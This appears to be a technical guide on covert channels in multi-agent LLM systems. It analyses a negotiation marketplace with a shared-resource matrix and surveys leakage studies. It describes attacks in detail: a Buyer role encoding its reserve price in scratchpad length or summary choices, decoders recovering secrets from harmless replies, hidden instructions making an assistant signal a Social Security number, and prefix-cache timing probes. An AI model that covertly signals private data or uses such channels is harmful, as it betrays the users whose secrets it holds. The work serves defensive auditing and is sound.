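The write operation checks only whether the file is locked. But a process can lock a file only if its in-use set is empty, so a process that tries to write can learn about the in-use set from the lock.

An attribute needs at least one R and one M to be a channel. For each attribute that has both, the auditor considers the operations that could detect a change and gives each case one of four labels:

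- L (legal): the sender and receiver already have a legal way to communicate.
- N (nothing useful): the receiver can't learn anything useful.
- S (same process): the sender and receiver are the same process.
- P (potential): this is a potential channel.

Kemmerer's summary table contains 28 labels, of which only four are P.

Finally, the auditor looks for a realistic way to use each potential channel. The sender must be able to change the attribute, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and they need some way to take turns. Suppose process A may read a file, while process B may write to it but not read it. A opens the file to send a 1 or leaves it closed to send a 0. B then tries to lock the file. If the attempt fails, A has sent a 1.

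Some potential channels fail this last test. In Secure Xenix, the receiver can detect whether the table of open files is full. The operation that starts a new process changes this table, so it gets an M. But it only increases a count inside an existing entry, so a sender can't use it to fill the table.

Kemmerer doesn't claim that the method finds every channel, and the result depends on how detailed the description is. When he repeated the analysis with a formal specification, he had to add an attribute that was missing from the matrix based on the English description. The program code might reveal another channel, because a real in-use set can hold only a limited number of entries and a process could fill it. The method also revealed several storage and timing channels in a real design for a secure network interface, and the designers changed the interface to block them or slow them down.

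### A matrix for the marketplace

In one version of the marketplace, the roles share as much as possible. They all work in one context, with an attention mask that hides each role's scratchpad from the others. When the context nears the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once (the context window), the orchestrator either has the current role summarize the older public messages or drops them. All roles can use the same tool, a database of past sales, and the operator occasionally trains the model on logs of old negotiations.

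As in the guide, the rows of the matrix below are operations and the columns are attributes. "States" are the stored hidden states of the public text, "Position" is the number of the next token, and "Space" is the room left in the context window. "Batch" is the group of requests that the server is processing together. "Tool" is whatever the database stores between calls, including its search history.

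| Operation | Scratchpads | Public text | States | Position | Space | Prefix cache | Batch | Tool | Weights | Delay | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write scratchpad | R, M | R | R | R, M | R, M | r | r | r | R | M | M |
| Speak | R | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M | r | r | r | R | M | M |
| Summarize history | R | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M | r | r | r | R | M | M |
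| Drop old text | r | R, M | r, M | r | R, M | r | r | r | r | | |
| Look up prefix cache | R | R | r, M | r | r | R, M | r | r | r | M | |
| Join a batch | R | R | r, M | r | r | r | R, M | r | r | M | |
| Call a tool | R, M | R | R | R, M | R, M | r | r | R, M | R | M | M |
| Update weights | R | R | r | r | r | r | r | r | R, M | | |
| User receives a reply | r | R | r | r | r | r | r | r | r | R | R |

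The last row is there because people outside the system are observers too. Without it, no operation in the matrix would read the delay or the token count, and an auditor following Kemmerer's rule would wrongly discard both.

Some entries are less obvious. The prefix cache can modify hidden states because the server loads stored ones from it, and batches can modify them through rounding. A tool's answer uses up positions and space because it goes into the scratchpad of the role that called the tool. Dropping old text frees space but doesn't lower the position counter. If it did, the counter and the remaining space would always add up to the size of the window, and the guide would treat them as one variable.

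The closure fills the first nine columns completely. Every operation reads the public text, which depends on Buyer's scratchpad whenever Buyer speaks, so every operation indirectly reads the scratchpad. This is correct but doesn't help find leaks. Kemmerer's example has a milder form of this problem, since the closure fills the entries for six of its ten attributes.

To find the leaks, the auditor can remove the permitted link by ignoring the M that "Speak" has under public text. Buyer's scratchpad can still affect the public text in two ways. A role can see its scratchpad when it writes a summary, and the length of the scratchpad affects how much old text the orchestrator drops.

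Kemmerer's label L also has to change. Like the narrower definition of a covert channel, it would excuse every leak between roles that are allowed to talk. In the marketplace, L should mean that the policy permits this particular flow. With Buyer as the sender, the columns then get these labels:

| Column | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpads | S | Only Buyer can read Buyer's scratchpad directly |
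| Public text | L or P | The policy permits Buyer's own messages, but not leaks through summaries or dropped text |
| States | P | Seller's tokens can attend to states that the model computed while the scratchpad was visible |
| Position | P | A longer scratchpad gives later public text higher position numbers |
| Space | P | A long scratchpad pushes out public messages |
| Prefix cache | P | Another customer may get a faster reply if the server has stored the same opening text |
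| Batch | P | Buyer's request can slow down other customers' requests |
| Tool | P | Seller may find traces of Buyer's searches |
| Weights | N or P | They don't change during a negotiation, but training on the logs could store the reserve in them |
| Delay | P | Seller's user can time Buyer's replies |
| Token count | P | It shows how much Buyer wrote in private, if the marketplace reports it to Seller's user |

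These channels would be easier to use than those in an operating system, where the sender and receiver must find a way to synchronize, because the orchestrator's fixed order of turns already synchronizes the roles.

The guide distinguishes channels that appear in every system with shared hardware from channels that a particular design creates. The batch column belongs to the first group as long as customers share a server. The operator can remove most of the others by changing the design, for example by recomputing the public text's hidden states or giving each role its own position counter or tool storage.

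Sometimes a design change is possible but too disruptive. Unix won't delete a directory that still contains files. A process with secret data can therefore add or remove a file in a directory, and a less privileged process can detect this by trying to delete the directory. Removing the rule would close the channel, but existing programs may depend on it. The marketplace might have a similar problem with token counts if its customers expect an itemized bill.

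### Remaining context space

Suppose the orchestrator limits the shared context to 4,000 tokens to save money. The marketplace's rules and the other two scratchpads take up 1,000, which leaves 3,000 for Buyer's scratchpad and the public history. Every public message is 100 tokens long, and there are already more than 20 of them. On each turn, Buyer rewrites its scratchpad, and the orchestrator then includes as many of the latest public messages as will fit.

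Buyer can now send a digit d by making its scratchpad 1,000 + 100d tokens long. That leaves room for 20 − d messages:

| Buyer's turn | Digit | Length of scratchpad | Public messages that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,700 tokens | 13 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,300 tokens | 17 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,500 tokens | 15 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,000 tokens | 20 |

Seller recovers the full reserve of 7350 in four turns by counting the messages it can see, without attending to any scratchpad tokens.

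Real messages vary in length, and a model can't control the length of its notes this precisely, so the channel would be noisier in practice. But information can leak without a deliberate code. If Buyer writes longer plans when an offer is close to its limit, Seller sees less of the history at those moments. Seller's user could check for this by asking Seller to quote the oldest message it can see.

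The orchestrator decides which public messages to include based on the length of private text, and protections inside the model don't stop this leak. It occurs even if the attention mask works perfectly, and recomputing the hidden states doesn't restore the words the orchestrator left out. Russinovich's substitution test would also miss the leak, because it replaces the hidden passage with another of the same length. Tracking labels could help, but only if the tracker covers decisions like the orchestrator's. FIDES permits this kind of leak, and LLMbda's rules are designed to stop it.

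This channel can also let Buyer interfere with the other roles. According to the guide, covert channels threaten integrity as well as secrecy, because they can let untrusted input influence a program that people rely on. If Buyer regrets an early bid of 6800, for example, it could write a long scratchpad to push that bid out of the context just before Mediator proposes a settlement.

In the guide's terms, this is a resource-exhaustion channel, in which the sender uses up something the receiver needs. The usual remedy is to divide the resource in advance. The orchestrator could reserve 2,000 tokens for the public history and limit Buyer's scratchpad to 1,000. If Buyer wrote more than that, it would push out only its own notes. The disadvantage is that the public history couldn't use the scratchpad's unused space.

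Separate prompts also remove the channel if the orchestrator chooses the history for each role independently. The channel returns if the orchestrator shortens the public history once for all roles to fit the role with the longest prompt.

### A shared summary

Kemmerer illustrates indirect reads with a login operation that reads the password file and updates a record of the active user. Another operation that reads only this record might still learn something about a password, depending on how the login operation updates the record. A shared summary can leak Buyer's scratchpad in the same way:

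| Operation | Buyer's scratchpad | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer summarizes the history | R | M |
| Seller speaks | r | R |

Suppose Buyer has raised its bid from 6000 to 6500, and Seller has lowered its price from 8000 to 7600. A model that sees only these messages might write, "Buyer offers 6500 and Seller asks 7600." If its context also contains "limit 7350", it might add that the two sides are close to a deal. If the limit is 6600 instead, it might add that a deal looks unlikely, and neither version mentions the limit.

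The summary also bypasses any filter on Buyer's messages if the orchestrator treats it as housekeeping and adds it directly to the public transcript. The other roles may trust it more than a message from Buyer because it looks like a neutral record.

Requiring the summary to consist only of exact quotations doesn't solve the problem. If Buyer may keep any 5 of 20 messages, there are

20! / (5! × 15!) = 15,504

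possible selections. That is more than the 10,000 possible reserves, so the choice of messages could encode the whole number without adding a word.

It is better to have the model write the summary in a separate call that receives only the public transcript. The probability of each possible summary, given the transcript, then doesn't depend on the reserve. The server has to process the transcript from scratch for this call, because cached states from Buyer's turn could carry private information into the summary.

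If the orchestrator requests a summary when the shared context is nearly full, the length of Buyer's scratchpad also affects when the summary is requested and which messages it covers. Summarizing after every 20 public messages removes this dependence.

Mediator would be a bad choice to write the summary if the policy lets it read both scratchpads, because a single summary could then leak both sides' limits.

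Even with these precautions, the closure would show that the summary depends on Buyer's scratchpad, because the summary describes bids that Buyer based on its reserve. The auditor can label this path L because those bids are already public.

### What the matrix can't show

An auditor can read the orchestrator's code and list everything it does, but no specification describes how the model's weights turn a prompt into a reply. Kemmerer discusses a similar difficulty in Ina Jo, a formal specification language that lets a designer leave a variable's new value unspecified. His rule is to assume the worst case, in which the new value may depend on every attribute in the system.

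The auditor has to treat a call to the model in much the same way, assuming, as in label tracking, that the whole reply, including its length, may depend on everything the model can read. This assumption is why all four rows in which the model writes text have an R for the scratchpads, the public text and the hidden states, and it is a large part of why the closure fills up so quickly. The matrix can therefore show that Buyer could encode its reserve in the length of its scratchpad, but not whether a particular model does so.

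Test results are also harder to interpret than in an operating system, where the guide recommends tests to confirm that a potential channel is real and an auditor can write a program that sends bits through it. In the marketplace, the auditor could instruct Buyer to vary the length of its notes and check whether Seller notices. A positive result would show that the channel works, but not how much Buyer leaks without such instructions. If Seller notices nothing, the reason may only be that this model followed the instructions badly.

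The method is also weak on timing channels. Kemmerer's separate criteria for them require that both sides have access to a clock and that the sender can change how long the receiver waits. He uses the matrix to find a channel in which one process varies how long it occupies the processor. But UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels* says the method works only for storage channels, and according to the guide, it is no more effective for timing channels than an ad hoc look at each operation. In the marketplace's matrix, six of the nine operations modify the delay, but the matrix doesn't show by how much or whether anyone could measure the change.

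Kemmerer also assumes that only one process is active at a time. The assumption holds for roles that take turns, but not for a server that handles many customers' requests at once.

A marketplace that rents its model usually can't inspect the server's code, so its auditor has to fill in the columns for the prefix cache and the batch from the provider's documentation. The auditor can test those entries only by sending requests to the running server and measuring the replies.

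## Experiments that change the secret and compare the outputs

An audit can show that Buyer could leak its reserve through the wording or length of a message, but finding out whether a particular model does so takes an experiment. The basic experiment is the substitution test, which changes only the reserve and compares what Seller receives.

If the software is deterministic, a single difference between the outputs refutes noninterference. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) explain in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* that one run can never refute it, because the violation is a difference between two runs.

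If the model samples its words, two runs usually differ even with the same secret, so the tester also has to repeat runs without changing the secret to see how much the output varies by chance. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a test of this kind for agents that are not allowed to use a customer's income. The test sets the income to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, keeps the rest of the task fixed, and runs the agent five times with each income. With so few repeats, it can detect only large effects.

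Comparing how often each output occurs under each secret can reveal leaks that counting disagreements between pairs of runs would miss. Suppose Buyer makes a counteroffer in 50% of runs with one reserve and 60% with another. Two runs disagree half the time whether they both have the first reserve or have different ones. A standard statistical test needs almost 400 runs with each reserve for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in counteroffer rates.

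Finding no difference doesn't prove noninterference. If a leak occurs in 1% of runs, 300 runs have a 5% chance of missing it. The leak may also appear only in conversations the tester didn't try, or only with other reserves, of which there are about 50 million possible pairs.

Changing only the reserve is also harder than it sounds. Bounite and Iklassov ran a security benchmark for agents and changed only Python's hash seed, a number that affected the order in which the program listed the agent's tools. Runs with the same seed gave identical results, but a new seed changed the outcome of up to 17% of an agent's test cases. A tester who changed both the reserve and the seed could mistake the seed's effect for a leak.

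He, Hou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Indistinguishable Agents* how the difference between two secrets limits any observer. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two reserves Buyer has. The best possible observer then guesses correctly with probability

½ (1 + D), where D = ½ Σ |P(v | r) − P(v | r′)|,

and the sum runs over everything the observer might see. In the earlier example with "Hi" and "Hello", D = ½ (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, so Seller guesses correctly 90% of the time.

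### Recovering numbers from unrelated answers

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison from two secrets to thousands. They describe the attack as a predicate inference game:

1. A challenger puts a secret into a model's context.
2. The attacker sends prompts from a permitted set and reads the replies.
3. The attacker guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question about the secret.

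The attacker first runs the same public model with secrets it chooses, to learn how the replies vary with the secret. During the game, it picks the answer that makes the observed replies most probable. When the secret is a number, the attacker guesses each digit instead of answering a yes-or-no question.

The experiment covered eight proprietary models available in April 2026. Each model received a secret random number with one, two, four or eight digits and an instruction never to reveal, hint at or encode it. The attacker then asked for something harmless, such as 20 random numbers, a recipe or a trivia quiz. For each model and secret length, Fairoze and colleagues drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies to each prompt for each secret. They trained small language models, called decoders, to predict the digits from the replies, and tested them on secrets not used in training.

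When asked directly, the models never revealed the secret in 160 attempts. But the decoders recovered every two-digit test secret from the harmless replies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A random two-digit number has log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and subtracting what remained gives the number of bits learned:

| Model | Uncertainty left | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 bits | 6.10 bits |
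| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 bits | 4.58 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 bits | 3.70 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 bits | 3.55 bits |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 bits | 1.43 bits |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 bits | 0.12 bits |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 bits | 0.02 bits |

A decoder can recover every digit and still be uncertain, because it only has to rank the right digit first. For Opus, the remaining 2.06 bits correspond to giving each correct digit a probability of about 49%. The 4.58-bit figure therefore probably understates how much the replies revealed.

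The decoders recovered 44% of four-digit secrets exactly on both Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An adaptive attack that decoded one digit at a time raised this to 82% on Opus but recovered only 23% on Gemini. After decoding the first digit as 7, for example, the attacker asked for 100 random numbers starting with 7, decoded the next digit from that list, and repeated this for the remaining digits. An attacker that is right 82% of the time has at most 0.7 bits of uncertainty about whether its guess is right, plus 18% of 13.3 bits for the cases where it is wrong, so it has learned at least 10.2 of the secret's 13.3 bits.

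With eight-digit secrets, the decoder recovered at most 41% of digits, on Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. Leading digits were the easiest to recover, and the decoder always found the first one on Gemini. The first digit of a price is also the most useful, because Seller can use it to work out the reserve to within 1,000.

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano resisted the attack much better. Fairoze and colleagues say neither model ever exceeded chance with secrets of four or more digits. That may be slightly too strong, since they also report recovering the first digit of Grok's eight-digit secrets more than 30% of the time.

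An attacker who has the model's weights doesn't need to train a decoder. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and asked it for lists of random even numbers. They discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. For each candidate PIN, they calculated how likely the model was to produce the remaining lists with that PIN in the prompt. With about 20 lists, the true PIN ranked first in 24 of 50 cases and in the top five in 36.

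Small differences in probability can reveal the PIN because they multiply across lists. If each list is 1.6 times as probable under the true PIN as under a wrong one, 20 lists together are about 12,000 times as probable under the true PIN. He et al. proved that no observer can do better than comparing probabilities in this way. An auditor who has the weights and the full prompt can therefore measure the strongest possible attack for a given pair of secrets and set of requests.

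The attack works only when the model's replies vary. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the model gave nearly the same list whatever the PIN, and the attack's accuracy fell to chance. The attack was also weaker on other models, recovering one PIN out of six exactly on Phi-3.5-Mini and none on OLMo-2-7B.

### How avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that models give the secret away by avoiding it. They define suppression as

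1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / (how often it would by chance).

The secret should make up 1% of random two-digit numbers. If it makes up only 0.37%, suppression is 0.63, the value measured for Opus. If the model never writes the secret, suppression is 1.

The adaptive attack makes this avoidance easy to see. Only ten four-digit numbers start with 735, so the absence of 7350 from a list of 100 such numbers is very unlikely to be chance. But avoiding one number can't explain how the attacker finds the first digit, since any list of 100 four-digit numbers leaves out at least 99% of the possibilities. The model must also change how often it writes related numbers, such as others starting with 7.

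The most direct evidence comes from contexts with several numbers, where decoders recovered the protected two-digit number from Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies in 54 to 62% of cases but stayed near or below the 1% chance level for the other numbers. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. That correlation mostly reflects the difference between models that leak and models that don't, and Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 despite suppressing less.

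Stricter instructions can make the leak worse. On Opus, a decoder trained with the standard instruction found 43% of the digits of two-digit secrets. It found 64% when the prompt contained a long confidentiality policy, but only 5% when the prompt just said, "Keep it private." The 5% may be low partly because the decoder wasn't trained with that instruction, but such a mismatch can't explain the increase under the stricter policy. Gemini leaked about equally under all five instructions tested.

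Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite on Qwen3-8B. Their decoder identified the correct condition out of five 79% of the time with a simple secrecy instruction, 60% when the prompt told the model not to let the password affect the numbers, and 44% when it warned of a leakage audit. The last two instructions target the secret's influence rather than its disclosure, which may be why they reduced the leak, although accuracy stayed above the 20% expected by chance.

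Training also seems to affect how much the replies reveal. Fairoze and colleagues tested an open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, at four stages of training. Its replies revealed 3.73 bits of a two-digit secret before the model had learned to follow instructions and 5.27 bits after the final stage. Because the leak was already high before the model could follow instructions, obedience to a secrecy instruction probably doesn't fully explain it.

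### What carries over to Buyer

The headline results are best cases, because Fairoze and colleagues report the prompt, decoder and number of replies that worked best for each model. They estimate that preparation costs $54 for two-digit secrets on Opus and about $5,000 for the adaptive attack on four-digit ones. An attacker pays this only once per model and could then use the decoder in every negotiation.

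Some conditions of the experiment match the marketplace better than others:

| Condition | In the experiment | In the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the secret | The attacker knows it | Seller knows that reserves have four digits |
| Protected value | The instruction names it | Buyer's instructions probably name the reserve |
| Practice on the same model | Through the public service | Possible if Seller's user knows which model Buyer uses |
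| Distribution of secrets | Uniformly random | Real prices cluster around market values; untested |
| Requests | Lists of random numbers leaked most | Offers and questions about a sale; untested |
| Role of the secret | The model never needs it | Buyer uses it for every bid; untested |

Other numbers in the context make the attack harder. When the context also held other four-digit numbers, the decoders recovered at most 2.3% of four-digit secrets on Opus and Gemini, well above the 0.01% expected by chance but far below 82%. Buyer's context is full of other prices, so the attack would probably be harder there too.

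Leakage also depends on the type of request. Recipes, quizzes and other open-ended text revealed nothing measurable about two-digit secrets on any model. But with one-digit secrets and 178 real user requests, the replies still leaked information after the experimenters removed every digit from them. A decoder that used only the meaning and style of the remaining text found the secret digit in 61% of cases on Opus, though nobody has shown this kind of leak for a four-digit secret.

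A trace of this kind is in the words Buyer says, all of which Seller is allowed to read, so separate prompts and recomputing hidden states don't remove it. A label tracker treats it as part of an approved release.

This also complicates the substitution test, since Buyer's bids are supposed to change with its reserve. A tester can avoid the problem by asking about something the reserve should not affect, such as the delivery address. For price messages, the tester can limit the comparison to runs with the same history and the same bid. If the rest of the wording still helps predict the reserve, Buyer is revealing more than its bid. Neither Fairoze's nor Bhardwaj's group ran such a test on a negotiation.

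Fairoze and colleagues used hidden instructions to make a personal assistant signal a nine-digit US Social Security number in harmless-looking replies. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials on Opus and 29 of 70 on Gemini, although neither model disclosed it when asked directly. The experiment shows what a model can transmit when an attacker sets up a code, but not how much it reveals in ordinary use.

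### Leaks between agents

In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, Lorup (2026) applied a substitution test to private scratchpads. One model with 7 billion parameters played both a proposer and a verifier in a shared context, and an attention mask hid each role's private reasoning from the other. Lorup replaced the proposer's private text with other text of the same length, left the proposer's public text unchanged, and measured whether the verifier's original reply became less probable.

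In three versions of the model, the replacement made the reply's tokens at least 5% less probable on average in 24 to 39% of cases. Replacing the verifier's private text had this effect on the proposer in only 2 to 7% of cases. When Lorup also stopped public tokens from attending to private text, all 13,734 comparisons gave exactly zero difference. This result follows partly from the design, but it confirms that the influence traveled through the hidden states of the public words, so recomputing those states would remove the influence.

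In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) studied what agents write to each other. Each of their 1,000 scenarios gives a system private data, typically 29 fields, but the task requires only about three. For example, an agent that schedules appointments needs a patient's name but not the diagnosis. They ran each scenario twice on each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. This gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

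| Where unneeded private data appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% of runs | 27.2% of runs |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% of runs |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% of runs |

In 41.7% of all runs with two agents, the final output was clean but an internal message or the memory contained data it shouldn't have. These were about 61% of the runs with any leak, so an audit of only the final output would have passed most of the leaking runs. Messages between agents leaked data in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest type of attack, so leaks didn't require hostile inputs.

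These models are old, and newer ones may do better. El Yagoubi and colleagues also count unnecessary sharing between trusted agents as a leak, even if no outsider sees the data. In the marketplace, that would be a violation only if the policy forbids the recipient to read the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested a filter that removed unneeded fields from internal messages and memory. It reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but it also reduced task completion from 78.6% to 73.9%.

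In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues varied which agent could see private data. Their test uses transcripts of meetings in which people discuss a secret about someone who joins later. The system has to summarize the meeting for everyone, including the public information but leaving out the secret. An Extractor lists what happened, a Checker classifies each item as public or private, and an Executor writes the summary. The Checker passes on either all the items, with the private ones marked, or only those it classified as public. In some versions, the Executor can also read the transcript.

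| What the Executor receives | Llama-3.1-70B: leaks / omissions | GPT-4o: leaks / omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Marked items and transcript | 24.0% / 23.5% | 5.0% / 20.0% |
| Public items and transcript | 3.0% / 19.5% | 15.0% / 9.0% |
| Marked items only | 13.0% / 23.5% | 8.5% / 10.0% |
| Public items only | 9.0% / 26.0% | 15.0% / 8.5% |
| Everything (a single agent does the whole task) | 29.5% / 23.5% | 23.0% / 12.0% |

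With the transcript available, sending only public items reduced leaks on Llama but increased them on GPT-4o, and both differences were statistically significant. One likely reason is that the Checker sometimes classifies a secret as public, and the Executor then receives it without a warning. The marketplace can avoid this problem because its orchestrator can identify private text by where a role wrote it, so no model has to judge the content.

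The benefit of using several agents is also less clear than it appears from the table. A single agent that followed the same steps leaked in only 3.0% of cases on Llama and 2.0% on GPT-4o, but it omitted public information more often than in any row of the table.

### False leaks and missed leaks

AgentLeak relied mostly on a language model to judge whether a text revealed private data, because searching for exact markers found only 8% of leaks. The judge scores how closely a text matches a private field, and a threshold determines what counts as a leak:

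| Threshold | Harmless texts flagged | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.72 (used in the study) | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 21.3% |

El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks. But false alarms push the rates up, and longer runs give the judge more chances to raise one. If the judge wrongly flags 4.8% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, a run with ten harmless texts has a 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39%, chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms probably didn't inflate the results much, since an expert who reviewed 100 reported leaks confirmed 94. Pattern matching also produced false alarms, for example by mistaking a ticket number for a Social Security number.

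The exact attention barrier is a better way to calibrate a judge, because it guarantees that hidden text can't affect the output. Any leaks the judge reports with the barrier on must be false. Russinovich found a false alarm rate of 3 to 4% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but 65% with a 4-billion-parameter model. If a judge reports leaks in 10% of ordinary runs and 4% of runs with the barrier, the barrier accounts for only the six-point difference.

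Lorup found that simpler measures can overstate or understate leakage. Counting shared four-word sequences suggested an 84% leak between masked roles, mainly because both roles were solving the same problem with the same formulas. Planting strange phrases in the private text suggested no leak, even with the mask off, because the model ignored the phrases.

A judge that looks only for meaning also misses statistical traces, however well calibrated it is. Finding a leak like the one through greetings requires many messages and the secret behind each one.

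Fairoze and colleagues tested how well the two approaches could determine whether a particular memory had been in Claude Opus 4.6's context when it wrote an email or other text. Each context contained a random selection of a user's memories. A judge that looked for explicit mentions detected 8.2% of the memories, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. At the same rate, a trained decoder detected 14.0%. In one case, the decoder correctly inferred that the context included a memory about reading books on adoption, although the email never mentioned the subject. All the memories came from one user's profile, so the size of the decoder's advantage may differ for other users.

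He and colleagues found similar leaks when a shopping agent talked to a store's assistant. In conversations that a judge considered clean, another model could tell which of two private backgrounds the customer had about 62 to 65% of the time. The agent had replaced private facts with vague phrases, such as "is going through a personal transition". Training the agent to satisfy the judge soon reduced explicit mentions to 2%, but the leak disappeared only when the agent stopped answering the assistant altogether.

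Decoders need calibration too. Fairoze and colleagues retrained theirs with the secrets randomly shuffled, and the advantage over chance fell to 0.02 or less, so the original results weren't an artifact of the training method. A decoder that finds nothing may be too weak. A tester could check this by adding a known leak, such as making Buyer say "Hello" in 60% of messages when the reserve is high and 40% when it is low. If the decoder can't detect that leak, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist.

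## Leaks measured in shared serving systems

Only someone who reads Buyer's messages can find traces in their wording. The shared server can also leak information to other customers, who never see the negotiation.

### How a matching prompt shortens the wait

Before a server produces the first token of a reply, it must compute keys and values for every part of the prompt that isn't in its prefix cache. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, the cache consists of blocks of 16 tokens. The program identifies each block by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the hash of the block before it. Two blocks therefore match only if all the tokens before them match too.

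In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured how much time a cache match saves with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU. A match of 1,024 tokens saved 68 milliseconds, and one of 4,096 tokens saved about 300 milliseconds. Providers keep cache entries for five minutes to 24 hours, and during that time others can test guesses about the cached text by timing replies.

Suppose Buyer's prompt begins with the marketplace's public rules, followed by "limit 7350" and a standard sentence. An attacker who knows the wording can send the rules with each possible limit in turn. Every guess matches the rules, and the right one also matches one more block, which saves about 68/64 ≈ 1 millisecond.

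Seller has no clock, so it can't use this leak without timestamps or a tool that can time requests. Seller's user has a clock but doesn't control how Seller's prompt begins. If Buyer's and Seller's prompts start differently, the user can't type anything that makes them match. Another customer of the same server can write a whole prompt, and so can an agent that holds the marketplace's access key. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, warn that hostile text could make such an agent probe other requests in its account.

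The cache can leak information even if Seller cannot measure response times, because a service may report how many prompt tokens came from the cache and may charge less for them. If the orchestrator passes these figures to Seller, Seller can read the number of cached tokens directly.

An audit published in 2025 found caches shared between users on 7 of 17 commercial services, and providers then limited sharing to requests from the same account. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI now separates caches by organization and Anthropic by workspace. vLLM shares its cache among all users by default, but a request can include a salt, a value that goes into the first hash so that only requests with the same salt can share cached entries.

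Separating accounts doesn't separate the marketplace's users from one another, because they all share its account. The marketplace could use a different salt for each role in each negotiation. If its provider doesn't accept salts, it could put a different random line at the top of each role's prompt. Either way, the server has to compute the rules again for every role.

The early attacks recovered text piece by piece. EarlyBird timed the first token of each reply and used a model trained to suggest likely continuations. It needed about 113 requests per recovered token. PromptPeek used the order of replies, because some servers first process the request that matches the most cached text. It sent dummy requests around each guess and checked whether the reply to the guess came back early. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) repeated EarlyBird's attack and recovered 92.4% of hidden tokens on a 14-billion-parameter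 model but only 6.2% on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Larger models take longer to process uncached text, which makes a match easier to notice.

### Restricting reuse or delaying replies

Full isolation closes this channel by preventing users from reusing each other's cached text, but it wastes computation. CacheSolidarity restricts reuse only after two users have shared cached text. Each cache entry records which user created it and whether it is flagged. When a second user's request matches the first user's entries, the server allows the match and flags the last entry they have in common. After that, other users can reuse text up to the flagged entry, but only their own entries beyond it.

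If one buyer's prompt is the rules followed by "limit 7350" and another's is the rules followed by "limit 4200", the second request flags the end of the rules. An attacker who then guesses 7350 matches only the rules, the same result as a wrong guess.

Pennas and colleagues state the guarantee as a noninterference theorem. If two cache states differ only in other users' data, the attacker's request produces the same sequence of hits and misses in both. The theorem assumes that the request matches neither the first entry in either state nor any unflagged entry. Read literally, the first-entry condition makes the theorem almost trivial, because a match has to begin at the first entry. A request that misses there misses everywhere, with or without the defense.

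In their discussion, they make the more useful claim that the system protects everything except secrets that are in the first entry or that an attacker guesses correctly on the first try. They estimate that a first guess would succeed for an average of 3.24% of prompts across four collections of real prompts. If there were 10,000 equally likely reserves, a first guess would succeed 0.01% of the time, and a wrong guess would flag the rules, which would block further guesses.

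Mirage leaves the cache shared and delays replies. Yan and Zhang reason that an attacker has to try many continuations of the same text, while ordinary users rarely do. Their program counts the different continuations each user sends after a sensitive text. By default, the first gets a reply at full speed. A second soon afterwards triggers a lockdown, during which the program holds replies until the wait reaches at least the 97th percentile of recent waits for uncached prompts. It delays all later tokens by the same amount so that they don't arrive in a burst.

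The guarantee uses δ, the largest advantage any test of first-token times could have in telling cache hits from misses during a lockdown. An advantage of 0 means the test does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right. If the program detects probing correctly and the gaps between later tokens add no information, a single reply carries at most δ bits about whether the guess was in the cache. Yan and Zhang estimated δ at about 0.06 with a classifier that used 20 timings per guess, but a better classifier might achieve a larger advantage.

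They also prove a minimum number of requests for recovering a secret. For Buyer's reserve, with one unprotected guess and almost no errors allowed, it is

1 + (13.3 − 1)/0.06 ≈ 206.

An attacker who tests one reserve at a time would need thousands of guesses. The guarantee doesn't cover the unprotected first guess, token counts or hardware effects. Since the program keeps a separate count for each authenticated user, an attacker with 100 accounts would apparently get 100 unprotected guesses, enough to try 1% of all reserves.

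In tests on the 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage reduced EarlyBird's success from 92.4% to 0.2%.

### Requests queued behind a match

CacheSolidarity and Mirage focus on replies to the attacker's guesses. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao studied what happens to the requests behind a guess.

A server works in steps. In each step it takes requests in order of arrival until it reaches a fixed number of tokens, such as 2,048, and it starts the next step immediately. If a guess is in the cache, the server skips the cached tokens and the requests behind it move forward. Each of them is served earlier by the full time saved.

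Suppose the guess is a text of 1,024 tokens followed by 100 new ones. The attacker sends an unrelated "listener" request of 1,948 tokens right behind it:
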